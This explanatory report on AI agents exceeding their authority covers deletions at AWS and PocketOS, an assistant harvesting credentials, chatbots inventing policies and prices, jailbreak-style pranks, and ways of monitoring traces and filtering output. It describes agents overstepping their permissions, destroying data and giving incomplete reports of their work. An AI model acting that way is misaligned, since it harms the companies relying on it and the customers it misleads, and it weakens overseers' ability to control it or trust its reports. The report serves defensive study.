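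Companies and outside observers may disagree about the cause of such an accident. Halamish and Tokarev summarise a news report about two outages in 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a fault and chose to delete and recreate part of a live environment. The tools that customers use to analyse their cloud costs were down for about 13 hours. Amazon's reply, which Halamish and Tokarev do not mention, was that the cause was user error. It said that a human engineer's role (a set of permissions) was wrongly configured, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool.

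Amazon's explanation and the news report are compatible. The role explains why AWS's systems accepted the deletion, but not why the agent chose such a drastic repair when an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller one. Amazon's point is more useful for prevention, because a company can correct a role in an afternoon but can't guarantee that an agent will use good judgement.

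*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes an agent that got past an obstacle by using too much access, though it destroyed nothing. During a routine code review, an AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer (settings that programs read when they start) and exposed live passwords among them. Udinmwen also reports that the assistant produced a statement that it had leaked passwords and personnel-system keys after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. The article's tags name a product of the security vendor NordLayer, so the account may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks.

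Least privilege would have helped here too, since a code review doesn't require live passwords. A company can at least replace an exposed password, but only after it notices the exposure.

Excess authority also makes an agent more useful to an attacker. After the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, investigators reported that attackers had hijacked the company's own AI tool.

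A widely repeated story from the same month appears to be wrong. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Even so, Örn (2026) stated in the headline of *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, a summary on the Swedish news site Omni, that an AI agent had deleted the season.

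TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed a failed backup and the "human factor", and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that this wording did not fully rule out AI. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that by 19 October TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff has to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

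TV4 investigated an accident at its own supplier and has not published the evidence, but its finding is still better supported than a claim from unnamed sources. The accident also shows that the last steps in such a loss don't require an agent. Someone had permission to delete the only finished copy, and the backup did not work.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Halamish and Tokarev, whose count is the most cited, collected 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, security news and online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7, with a series of prompts, to remove irrelevant reports and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 verified cases of damage, including 188 in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an attacker. The most common kind of real-world damage in the study was deletion of data or code, with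 65 cases.

The figure of 188 is imprecise. The study divides its cases into groups of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218, matching neither of its totals. It also describes the 188 once as cases without an attacker and once as cases that involved a company's live systems, though a case can be one without the other.

The study applies the word "enterprise" loosely. One of its examples is a single GitHub complaint that Claude Code had deleted much of a user's Windows drive, including personal profiles. In another, a user asked an agent to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, between the user's own accounts. The study counts robotaxis that stopped in traffic as service disruptions. It also includes a publicly accessible database that exposed customer records from the retailer Sears, an ordinary storage fault that can happen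 without any action by an agent.

Some cases may be duplicates or out of date. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. These seem more likely to be versions of one story than three identical bills. The study, dated 28 May, also says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had announced a full recovery a month earlier. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the kind of public database that such counts draw on, gives the outage as 30 hours. That number probably comes from Crane's post, where it is the time that had passed when Crane wrote it.

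The trend is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, when coding agents were spreading quickly. Accidents would increase with use even if agents became somewhat safer, and each famous accident makes people more likely to report the next one. The study doesn't give the number of agents or tasks, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from it. It does show that destructive accidents have happened with several products. As the researchers argue, many others probably remain private. Cyera sells products for monitoring and controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

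Surveys can include accidents that companies never made public. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the vendor Cequence Security. EMA asked 202 technology and security leaders, and 65% said that agents had acted outside their intended scope. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 6.6 percentage points either way. That margin doesn't cover bias in how EMA found its respondents or in how they understood "scope". Acting outside scope could mean anything from opening an extra file to deleting a database.

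Measurable impact occurred at 29% of the enterprises, and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it did material harm. These add up to 64.6%, which suggests that the headline figure of 65% combines the two groups. If so, more than half of the enterprises counted in it had stopped the problem in time.

The 65% also counts companies, not tasks. If an agent exceeds its scope in one task out of 100, a company that runs 105 tasks has a 65% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.99^105). If the rate is one in 10,000, the company reaches the same 65% after about 10,500 tasks. The survey result is consistent with both rates, even though one is a hundred times lower than the other.

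EMA's figures on permissions are more informative because they concern how companies work, not how often something went wrong. Only 32.7% of respondents gave agents least-privilege access, yet 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, so at least 61% were confident without applying least privilege. Only 34.2% checked an agent's authority at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped or paused indefinitely, and according to EMA many of them were never cleaned up, although they had received credentials and access to live systems. Another agent might find those leftover credentials.

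Responses are also often slow. While 32.2% of respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Even a response within minutes would have been too slow to stop the deletion at PocketOS, so better alerts can't replace limits on what an agent may do.

*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which the security vendor Trellix questioned 600 security chiefs and found "AI agent insider risk" at 95% of companies. Neither this figure nor EMA's 65% is an accident rate, and the two don't contradict each other because a company can have a risk without having had an accident.

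### Ordinary access faults or a new risk

Many commentators regard these accidents as old access problems with a new tool. Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma, a maker of database tools, calls them failures of tools rather than agents in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Bekele, in *The 9-Second Database Wipe*, attributes every failure at PocketOS to human design decisions, such as not checking what the key could do. NHI Mgmt Group's *Agent inflicted damage is reshaping enterprise AI governance* treats Cyera's cases as evidence of an identity and access problem. Railway's interface handled the agent's request like any other authorised request, and a script sending the same command would have deleted the same volume.

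Cyera disagrees, and its *The Helpful Agent Problem* describes agents that pursue goals on their own as a new category of risk because they can misuse privileged access in ways that look technically correct. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* adds that the main guides to agent security mostly assume an attacker, although it acknowledges that a 2026 list from the security organisation OWASP includes accidents without one. Abdelwahab also thinks agents behave differently from people, because an agent's interpretation of its task can drift and it tends to continue after a mistake where a person might stop and ask for help. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company whose own interface contributed to the accident.

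The key at PocketOS is the best argument that agents make excess permissions more dangerous than ordinary scripts do. A script written to change domains would have used the key only for that, whatever else it permitted. It would not have responded to a failed login by searching unrelated files for another way in. The excess permission was already a fault, but it was unlikely to cause harm until a program that improvises could find it. Companies have tolerated many such permissions because nobody used them, but that reason is weaker once agents can read the files that contain the keys.

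Access limits remain the most reliable remedy, since they work whether an agent, a script or an engineer starts the deletion. They are less effective when the harmful action resembles the task. The agent that moved the 1,446 USDT needed permission to trade, and closing a position can legitimately involve moving money. A cap on each transfer would have reduced the amount at risk, but the agent could still have moved smaller amounts against the user's wishes.

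## Recording and checking what agents do

Limits on an agent's authority reduce the damage it can do, but it can still cause harm with the permissions its task requires. A refund agent must be able to pay refunds, so its access rights won't stop it from paying the wrong amount. To find such mistakes, a company needs a record of the agent's work and a way to check it.

### What a useful trace holds

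The invented trace below comes from an online shop that lets its agent pay refunds of up to €100 without asking anyone. The shop's policy requires a photo when a customer reports damage.

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Start of run | Refund agent version 2.3, system prompt version 14, model snapshot of 1 September; signed-in customer 5521; agent works under the account "refunds" |
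| 14:02:06 | Customer's message | The kettle in order 8812 arrived broken; photo attached |
| 14:02:08 | Retrieval | Refund policy, version of 3 March, section on damaged goods |
| 14:02:10 | Tool call `find_order` | Argument: order 8812. Result: kettle €40, toaster €55, both paid for |
| 14:02:13 | Tool call `open_photo` | Argument: photo for order 8812. Result: error, file not found |
| 14:02:16 | Approval | Not requested, because the amount is below €100 |
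| 14:02:17 | Tool call `issue_refund` | Arguments: order 8812, €95. Result: paid |
| 14:02:19 | Answer to customer | The refund for the broken kettle is on its way |

The agent made two mistakes: it refunded the toaster as well as the kettle, and it paid without seeing the required photo. The version numbers help engineers find the cause. If wrong refunds began with version 14 of the system prompt, engineers can compare that version with version 13. The policy version would show whether the agent had followed an outdated rule.

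OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span. Its conventions for tool calls and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover most of this trace. The table lists the fields as of April 2026.

| Information | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its version | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, when available |
| Model requested and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, when available |
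| Text of the system prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Source of retrieved documents | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Yes, but it identifies the collection and not the document |
| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Person who asked, and any approval | None in the agent and tool entries | No |

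With these defaults, the shop's trace would show that `open_photo` ended in an error and that `issue_refund` ran, but not that the agent paid €95. A developer has to turn on recording for arguments and results and add fields for the customer and the approval.

OpenTelemetry leaves the contents out because they are often large and sensitive. When volume or confidentiality is a concern, it recommends storing them separately, where the company can restrict who reads them, and putting only a reference in the trace. The exposure of DeepSeek's logs showed that this caution is justified.

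OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. They still had the status "Development" there, and by 21 August the project had made no official release. A company that builds checks on the conventions' field names should therefore stay on a fixed version.

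Arguments and results also help engineers find out who has to repair a failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 1,196 failure episodes from 229 software projects on GitHub. The largest group, 26.3%, were failures in an external tool or interface, and in another 14.9% the agent misused a tool. Both can produce the same failed tool call. In the shop, the agent may have asked for the wrong file, or the customer's upload may have failed. The argument in the trace shows which file the agent requested, so an engineer can check whether it was the right one.

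Li and colleagues placed 77.3% of the episodes in the stage where the agent carries out its plan and reacts to results, which a trace of tool calls covers best. Their sample favours failures that developers noticed and reported, and it ends in mid-2025. They also found that external tool failures and tool misuse each made up only 2.8% of cases in academic papers, where planning and perception received more attention. Two people who independently labelled 150 of the GitHub episodes agreed fairly well, but not closely, on the type of failure (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65).

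### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The refund agent's answer to the customer mentions neither the toaster nor the missing photo. A manager who read only the answer would think the agent had handled the complaint correctly.

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because every sentence in the report may be true. Instructing the agent to mention every obstacle doesn't guarantee a complete report. It is more reliable to have the software around the model attach a list of failed tool calls to each report, because the software can record a failed photo request whether or not the model mentions it. For the same reason, the software, rather than the agent, should write the trace and store it where the agent has no permission to change it.

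The software must also record what actually happened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant whose call to the model failed during a weekly review. A fallback program output leftover headings instead of the review, but the job's status file still recorded that the model had done the work. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Three ways to check a trace

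A company can apply fixed rules to the agent's actions, compare its behaviour with what is normal, or have a second model read the trace. The delays in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | Fixed rules | Comparison with normal behaviour | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One proposed action and the facts it depends on | Counts and amounts from past and current traces | A whole trace and written criteria |
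| Output | Allow, block or ask a person | A score for how unusual a run or a period is | A verdict with a reason |
| Delay | Milliseconds | Seconds for one odd action, hours or days for a gradual change | Seconds to minutes |
| Main cost | Staff time to write and update the rules | Storage, and staff time for false alarms | One or more model calls per trace, and staff time for false alarms |
| Typical miss | A harmful action that the rules permit | A rare mistake that looks ordinary | A mistake that the trace does not show or that the model finds plausible |

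The shop might apply these rules to each refund:

```
before issue_refund(customer, order, amount):
    if the order does not belong to the customer:  block
    if amount + earlier refunds > price paid:      block
    if amount > €100:                              ask a person
    otherwise:                                     allow
```

The rules would allow the €95 refund because the customer had paid exactly €95 for the order. Changing the tool could prevent the mistake more easily than adding another rule. If `issue_refund` accepted an item instead of an amount, the payment system would look up the price, and the agent would have to name the toaster to refund it.

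Comparison with normal behaviour would also miss this one refund, since many customers return a whole order, but it can reveal a repeated mistake. Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day, and about 100 of them normally cover a whole order. The standard deviation of that count is about 9.5 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), so an alarm set three standard deviations above normal goes off at 129. If a new system prompt makes the agent refund the whole order by mistake in 5% of the other 900 cases, the count rises to about 145, and the alarm will probably go off by the end of the first day. If the mistake affects only 1% of those cases, the count rises to about 109, and the alarm probably won't go off. If the agent has made the mistake since its first day, the company will treat the inflated count as normal.

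A second model is most likely to catch a single wrong refund, because it can compare the customer's complaint with the amount paid. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per trace and $2 per million tokens, reading each trace would cost 2 cents, or $20 a day for 1,000 traces. Staff time is the larger expense. If five of the day's 1,000 refunds are wrong, and the model flags four of them along with 2% of the correct ones, staff receive about 24 flags, of which only four are for wrong refunds. At five minutes each, checking the flags takes two hours.

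The company can reduce this work by combining the checks. A simple program can find the traces in which a tool call failed and the agent paid anyway, which would include the refund for order 8812. The second model might then read only those traces.

### Stopping an action or reporting it afterwards

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for any alert to have stopped it. Preventing such a loss requires a check between the agent and the tool that holds the action until it is approved.

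Fixed rules suit checks made before an action runs because they are fast. A second model can also review actions in advance, but at five seconds per review, it would add more than three minutes to a task with 40 tool calls, so it makes sense to reserve these reviews for irreversible actions. A system can also block an action that departs from the agent's past behaviour, for example when an agent that has never deleted anything tries to delete a storage volume.

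Alerts sent after an agent has acted are still useful when damage builds up slowly or someone can reverse it. For example, an end-of-day alert can prevent another week of wrong refunds, though it can't automatically recover the ones already issued that day.

While an agent waits for a person to approve an action, its unfinished task has to be stored somewhere. Companies often run agents in containers, packages of software that an operator can stop and replace at any time. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that run in containers and use LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents. Of these, 265 needed to keep conversations, paused tasks or other memories between requests. An ordinary restart erased this information in 37.4% of the 265, and replacing the container erased it in 41.5%.

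Among the 56 systems that paused for a person and had enough evidence to assess, 23 lost the paused task on a restart. For example, a manager could try to approve a refund and find that the request no longer existed. The agent would not have done anything forbidden, so rules on its actions would not raise an alarm. A separate check could look for requests that have waited too long or disappeared without a decision, if the list of requests is stored outside the container.

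The opposite failure is an action that happens twice. When the software resumes an interrupted task, it may repeat the step it was on. Mastouri and colleagues interrupted tasks on two systems that used LangGraph's production server, and both systems later repeated the interrupted step, including its call to the model. The researchers did not test a real payment, but the same repetition could send a payment twice. The shop's rules would block a second refund of €95 because the total would exceed the price of the order, but they would allow a second refund of €40 for the kettle, because €80 is less than €95. The shop could prevent both duplicates by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system reject any number it has already processed.

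The study also found that 6% of the 433 systems used one fixed conversation identifier for every request, so all users of each of these systems shared a single conversation. A trace can expose this fault if it records both the conversation and the customer, because the same conversation will appear under several customers' names.

Mastouri and colleagues checked their reading of the code by running 12 of the systems and restarting, stopping or replacing their containers. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. The predictions are therefore fairly reliable, but the percentages apply to public projects that use one toolkit. A company with its own operations team may do better.

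### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

The checks above only help with failures that somebody has anticipated. Wu, an independent researcher, describes failures that got past the checks on the personal assistant with the faulty weekly review. Wu runs the assistant on a single computer, where it performs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and news, and sends the results to a chat app. It had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which automatically compare its code and settings with written rules every day.

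Wu documented 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu reports that they stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, although the study also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures.

In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote a note about a finished task in a file that the surrounding software used for control. Any text in that file caused the model to answer with a code word meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removed the code word before sending each message, so the user received no replies even though every component had worked as designed.

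In the 60-day case, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied them access. The tools Wu used to investigate were denied access too, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu had to rule out six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's own log.

Another failure turned an error page into a false industry report:

1. A nightly job collected text from about 290 notes, and one of them contained a damaged character.
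2. The damaged character cut short a request to the model, and the server returned an error message.
3. The job wrote its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the system saved them as if they were findings from the notes.
4. In the next step, a model had to look for connections among the findings. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist.
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

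Sending error messages to a separate channel fixed the problem. A second model that read only the finished report might well have found it plausible, but one that also read the saved findings could have noticed the error messages. A fixed rule could have stopped the job as soon as an error message appeared among its findings, but nobody had thought to write one.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how well the governance checks had worked. The checks had fully prevented none of the incidents and had given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause belonged to a category that the checks had never covered. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

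Neither percentage measures how well such checks work in general. The study covers only incidents, and a failure that a check prevented would not have become one, so the 0% is almost guaranteed. The 87% is Wu's own judgement and appears to include checks rated as only half effective. The study does show that fixing an error in one place may not be enough. Two days after Wu fixed a programming error in one script, an automated tool introduced the same error into eight others. In all eight, a guard caught the resulting crash and skipped the new safety check, and every test still passed.

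The checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of the 827 governance checks ran no code and reported success. Wu found them after deliberately breaking a rule and noticing that its check did not respond. A company can use the same idea, a seeded test, on every rule meant to block an agent's actions. It should also test what happens when a check crashes, since a check that lets actions through when it fails gives no protection.

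Wu also set up a model to review the previous day's output. It found real faults, including an invented claim in a digest and two bugs in its own software. It also wrongly reported that some text had been cut off, because it had seen only part of that text. A second model may therefore reduce how much people have to read, but people also need to check it for mistakes.

The study covers one system with one human operator over eight weeks. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the failures without independent raters, and Claude drafted the paper. Wu included only silent failures that were later discovered. This selection explains much of the contrast with Microsoft's model-serving platform, where automatic monitoring detected 74% of severe incidents. Wu was also an unusually attentive user who set aside 30 minutes a week to read the assistant's output. A company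 where nobody reads most of an agent's output would probably find fewer of the agent's failures.

### How long a deployer must keep logs

A company that deletes its traces after 30 days could not have reconstructed the start of Wu's 60-day failure. The EU AI Act will require companies using high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months, monitor the systems and assign competent people to oversee them, according to *Article 26*, the European Commission's guide to deployers' duties.

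The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in use on the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

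According to the text published by activeMind.legal, the deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those that the system generates automatically and that are under the deployer's control. It does not require the deployer to add tool arguments that the system never recorded. A separate duty on providers governs what a high-risk system must be able to log. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, may change how long the deployer must keep logs.

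IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test this by choosing one agent action from five months ago and asking an employee to reconstruct who requested it, what the agent did and who approved it.

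## Chatbots that mislead customers, and the filters meant to stop them

A customer chatbot can cost its company money without opening a forbidden file or calling a tool, because what it tells a customer may count as a promise by the company. The log will contain an ordinary question and a fluent answer, and only someone who knows the company's policy can tell that the answer is wrong.

Sometimes a customer asks an honest question and the chatbot invents a policy or a price. At other times a customer deliberately talks the chatbot out of its instructions, often for fun, and publishes the result. The honest customer may lose money, whereas the prankster isn't misled and the harm is mostly embarrassment for the company. A filter that looks for suspicious requests can help only against pranksters, because honest questions don't look suspicious.

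### False answers to honest questions

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the lower prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. But the page it linked to, on the same website, said the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

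Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error from a customer, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, and the case went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

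Air Canada offered three defences. First, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called the argument remarkable and said a chatbot is just part of the company's website. Second, the airline said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to double-check one part of a website against another. Third, the airline relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the decision leaves open whether well-written terms could protect a company.

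Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a company owes the customer reasonable care and carelessly makes an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees raised the total to $812.02. The damages seem to be $10 too low. The two fares in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36 and mistakenly changed Moffatt's correct calculation.

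Commentators often use the case as an example of hallucination, including Amiram Shachar, head of the security company Upwind, who is quoted in *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). But Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the answer in advance. If so, the false statement would be a misconfiguration that a better model would not have prevented.

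In April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS accident, invented a login policy. Users had found that the program logged them out when they switched between devices. When someone emailed the support address for help, the chatbot replied as "Sam" and said the logouts were expected under a new policy. According to eWeek, the email said that a subscription worked on only one device "as a core security feature".

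The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and Goldman reports, without giving a number, that some users cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised for the incorrect answer. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* gives the probable cause of the logouts as a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which operation finishes first. The fault created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Cursor fixed it, refunded the developer who raised the issue and began to label AI-written support emails.

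The invented policy annoyed customers and helped hide a real fault. Several people had reported the same problem, and the chatbot attributed it to the policy. A company can reduce this risk by counting support messages by topic, regardless of how the chatbot answers them. Cursor had recently changed how it secured sessions, so a sudden rise in messages about logouts would have given its engineers reason to check that change.

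Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026) retells a CBC report about a customer named Giacomelli who wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership BMW Toronto. "Quinn" offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars by text message and proposed meeting the same day to complete the sale. An employee then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was a mistake. The dealership thought the car was worth about $20,000.

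The offer matched, to the cent, what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (the headline converts the difference to US dollars) relays the sales manager's explanation that an employee had miscommunicated and the chatbot mistook the debt for the price the dealership would pay. The dealership had also let the chatbot make offers without checking them against a valuation of the car, and a simple price limit in the software would have stopped this offer.

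BMW Toronto honoured the offer after CBC contacted it. It now lets only human employees present buyback offers, and says it will tell customers when they are dealing with AI. The rule on offers addresses the cause more directly, because an offer labelled as coming from AI can still be $7,000 too high.

In all three cases, the company's automatic monitoring apparently raised no alert. A customer's screenshot exposed Air Canada's error after three months, and forum posts exposed Cursor's within days. At BMW Toronto, an employee noticed the mistake before anyone paid, because a sale still required a person.

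Continuous evaluation can find some false answers if its fixed tasks include questions about company policy. For example, the correct answer to "Can I apply for a bereavement fare after my trip?" is "no". If Air Canada's chatbot gave every customer the same text, one test question would have revealed the error. This works less well for answers like Sam's, because few people would have thought to ask about a login policy that didn't exist.

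### Whether a company must honour its chatbot's words

Carl Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, tells companies in *You can't blame the AI* that whatever their AI writes to customers is legally their own statement. He relies mainly on a ruling of 9 June 2026, in which the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection.

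Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's argument about the linked page. Some companies print "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, but these decisions suggest that courts may not accept such a warning as a substitute for accuracy.

Heaton's advice is prudent, but the rulings are narrower than his summary of the law. Google built and ran its own system, and the publishers were third parties whose reputation it had damaged. A shop that rents a chatbot and misinforms a buyer is in a different position. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is closer to the shop's case, but it is a small claims decision in which the airline did little to support its defence.

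The BMW case never went to court. Carscoops writes that Giacomelli and the chatbot had agreed on a deal, while The Drive reports that he had made a slightly higher counteroffer instead of accepting. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought Giacomelli could still reasonably believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had written "let's lock it in" and named a time.

These customers also differ from people who manipulate a chatbot, because they reasonably believed what it told them. Under the test Rivers applied, someone who coaxed a chatbot into an absurd promise would struggle to show that they had reasonably relied on it.

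### Customers who talk a chatbot out of its instructions

The best-known absurd promise came from a chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership, in late 2023. Fullpath supplied the chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* describes how a programmer asked it for software code, and it wrote the code instead of steering the conversation back to cars. After his screenshots spread, others began testing the chatbot too. One user got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and call this "a legally binding offer".

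The Autopian could not confirm the screenshots because Fullpath had largely restricted the chatbot by the time the publication's reporters tried it, about a day later. The dealership dropped the chatbot.

In January 2024, according to Fortune (2024), a London musician named Ashley Beauchamp could not get the parcel company DPD's chatbot to connect him with a human, so he asked it for a joke. The chatbot went on to swear at him and write a poem about how bad the company was. HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'* reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the service.

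If DPD's explanation is right, the incident was also a misconfiguration. The customer provoked the chatbot, but the update had removed or weakened whatever normally kept it polite. A company can keep a list of such provocations and test the chatbot with them after every update, along with its questions about policy.

Both episodes were harmless, but they resemble prompt injection, an attack in which text from a user or a document leads a model to disregard its owner's instructions. The attack works because the model receives instructions and all other text in the same stream. The company therefore needs limits outside the model, as it does with agents. The chatbot in Watsonville could write that it had sold a car, but it apparently had no tool for selling one. A chatbot with access to the order system could have turned the joke into a real order.

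### Four kinds of content filter

A content filter needs time to check an answer, but many chatbots display answers word by word as the model writes them. The software must either hold the text back until the check is complete or risk withdrawing a sentence the customer has already read.

| Filter | What it reads | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | The characters of one message | Meaning and context |
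| Trained classifier | Usually one message or the latest exchange | The company's policies, and any kind of harm absent from its training |
| General model with a written policy | The whole conversation and the policy | Facts that the policy does not contain |
| Check against source documents | The answer and the documents found for it | Whether the documents are right, current and complete |

A keyword rule searches a message for listed words or patterns. It costs almost nothing, takes a fraction of a millisecond and gives the same result every time. A list of swear words would have caught the DPD chatbot's swearing, but not its insulting poem if the poem contained only ordinary words. Adding "useless" to the list would also block an apology to a customer whose parcel arrived in a useless state. Rules work better for text with a fixed form, such as sums of money. A rule that recognises these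 could have sent every offer from BMW Toronto's chatbot to an employee.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as hate, violence or sexual content. It gives each message a score for each category, and the software flags the message when a score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad messages but also flags more good ones. The vendor chooses the categories, and Air Canada's polite answer about bereavement fares would score close to zero in all of them. Some classifiers look specifically for prompt injection in the customer's message, but Moffatt had asked an ordinary question that contained none.

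The third method gives a general language model the conversation and a written policy, and asks whether the chatbot has broken the policy. The policy might forbid the chatbot to agree on prices, discuss politics or criticise the company. The model could flag the one-dollar Tahoe as an unauthorised promise even if nobody had foreseen it. This method has the same drawbacks as using a second model to check an agent's trace, and the customer's text may also influence the model. It could not have detected that Air Canada's answer was false without the airline's fare rules, because many companies do grant refunds within 90 days.

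The last method compares the answer with the company's documents. In outline, the software:

1. splits the answer into separate claims;
2. searches the company's documents for passages about each claim;
3. has a model judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither;
4. holds back an answer that contains a contradicted or unsupported claim.

Air Canada's answer contained at least two claims. It was true that the airline offers lower fares after a death in the family, but the linked page contradicted the claim that customers can apply after they have travelled. A working check with access to that page should have stopped the answer. Sam's answer would instead have failed because no document mentioned a limit of one device.

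The software has to block unsupported claims to catch invented policies like Sam's, but this blocks correct answers too whenever the search fails to find the right page. The method also assumes that the documents are correct, so a chatbot that repeats an outdated price list passes the check.

The BMW offer shows another weakness. The information the dealership gave its chatbot presumably included $27,162.79 as the amount of the loan. A check that only looks for the number in the source would approve the offer. To catch the error, the check would have to establish that the number is a debt in the source and a price in the answer.

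### How well filters detected real incidents

In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues tested filters on conversations that had embarrassed or harmed the organisations behind the chatbots. They work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so benefits if filters alone look inadequate. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from a public database, social media and news sites, and kept the 68 text conversations that had credible evidence and a published transcript of all or a large part of the exchange.

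The researchers also made a safe version of each of these unsafe conversations. They kept the customer's messages, had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft better replies for the chatbot, and edited those replies by hand. A good filter should therefore flag the original and pass the corrected version, even when the customer provokes the chatbot in both.

Le Jeune and colleagues attributed the incidents in 52 of the 68 conversations (76%) to flaws in the model, 10 (15%) to deliberate abuse and 6 (9%) to technical flaws. Classifying a few conversations differently would change the two smaller shares considerably. The researchers conclude that the limitations of language models are the main risk for deployers, ahead of faulty implementation and attacks.

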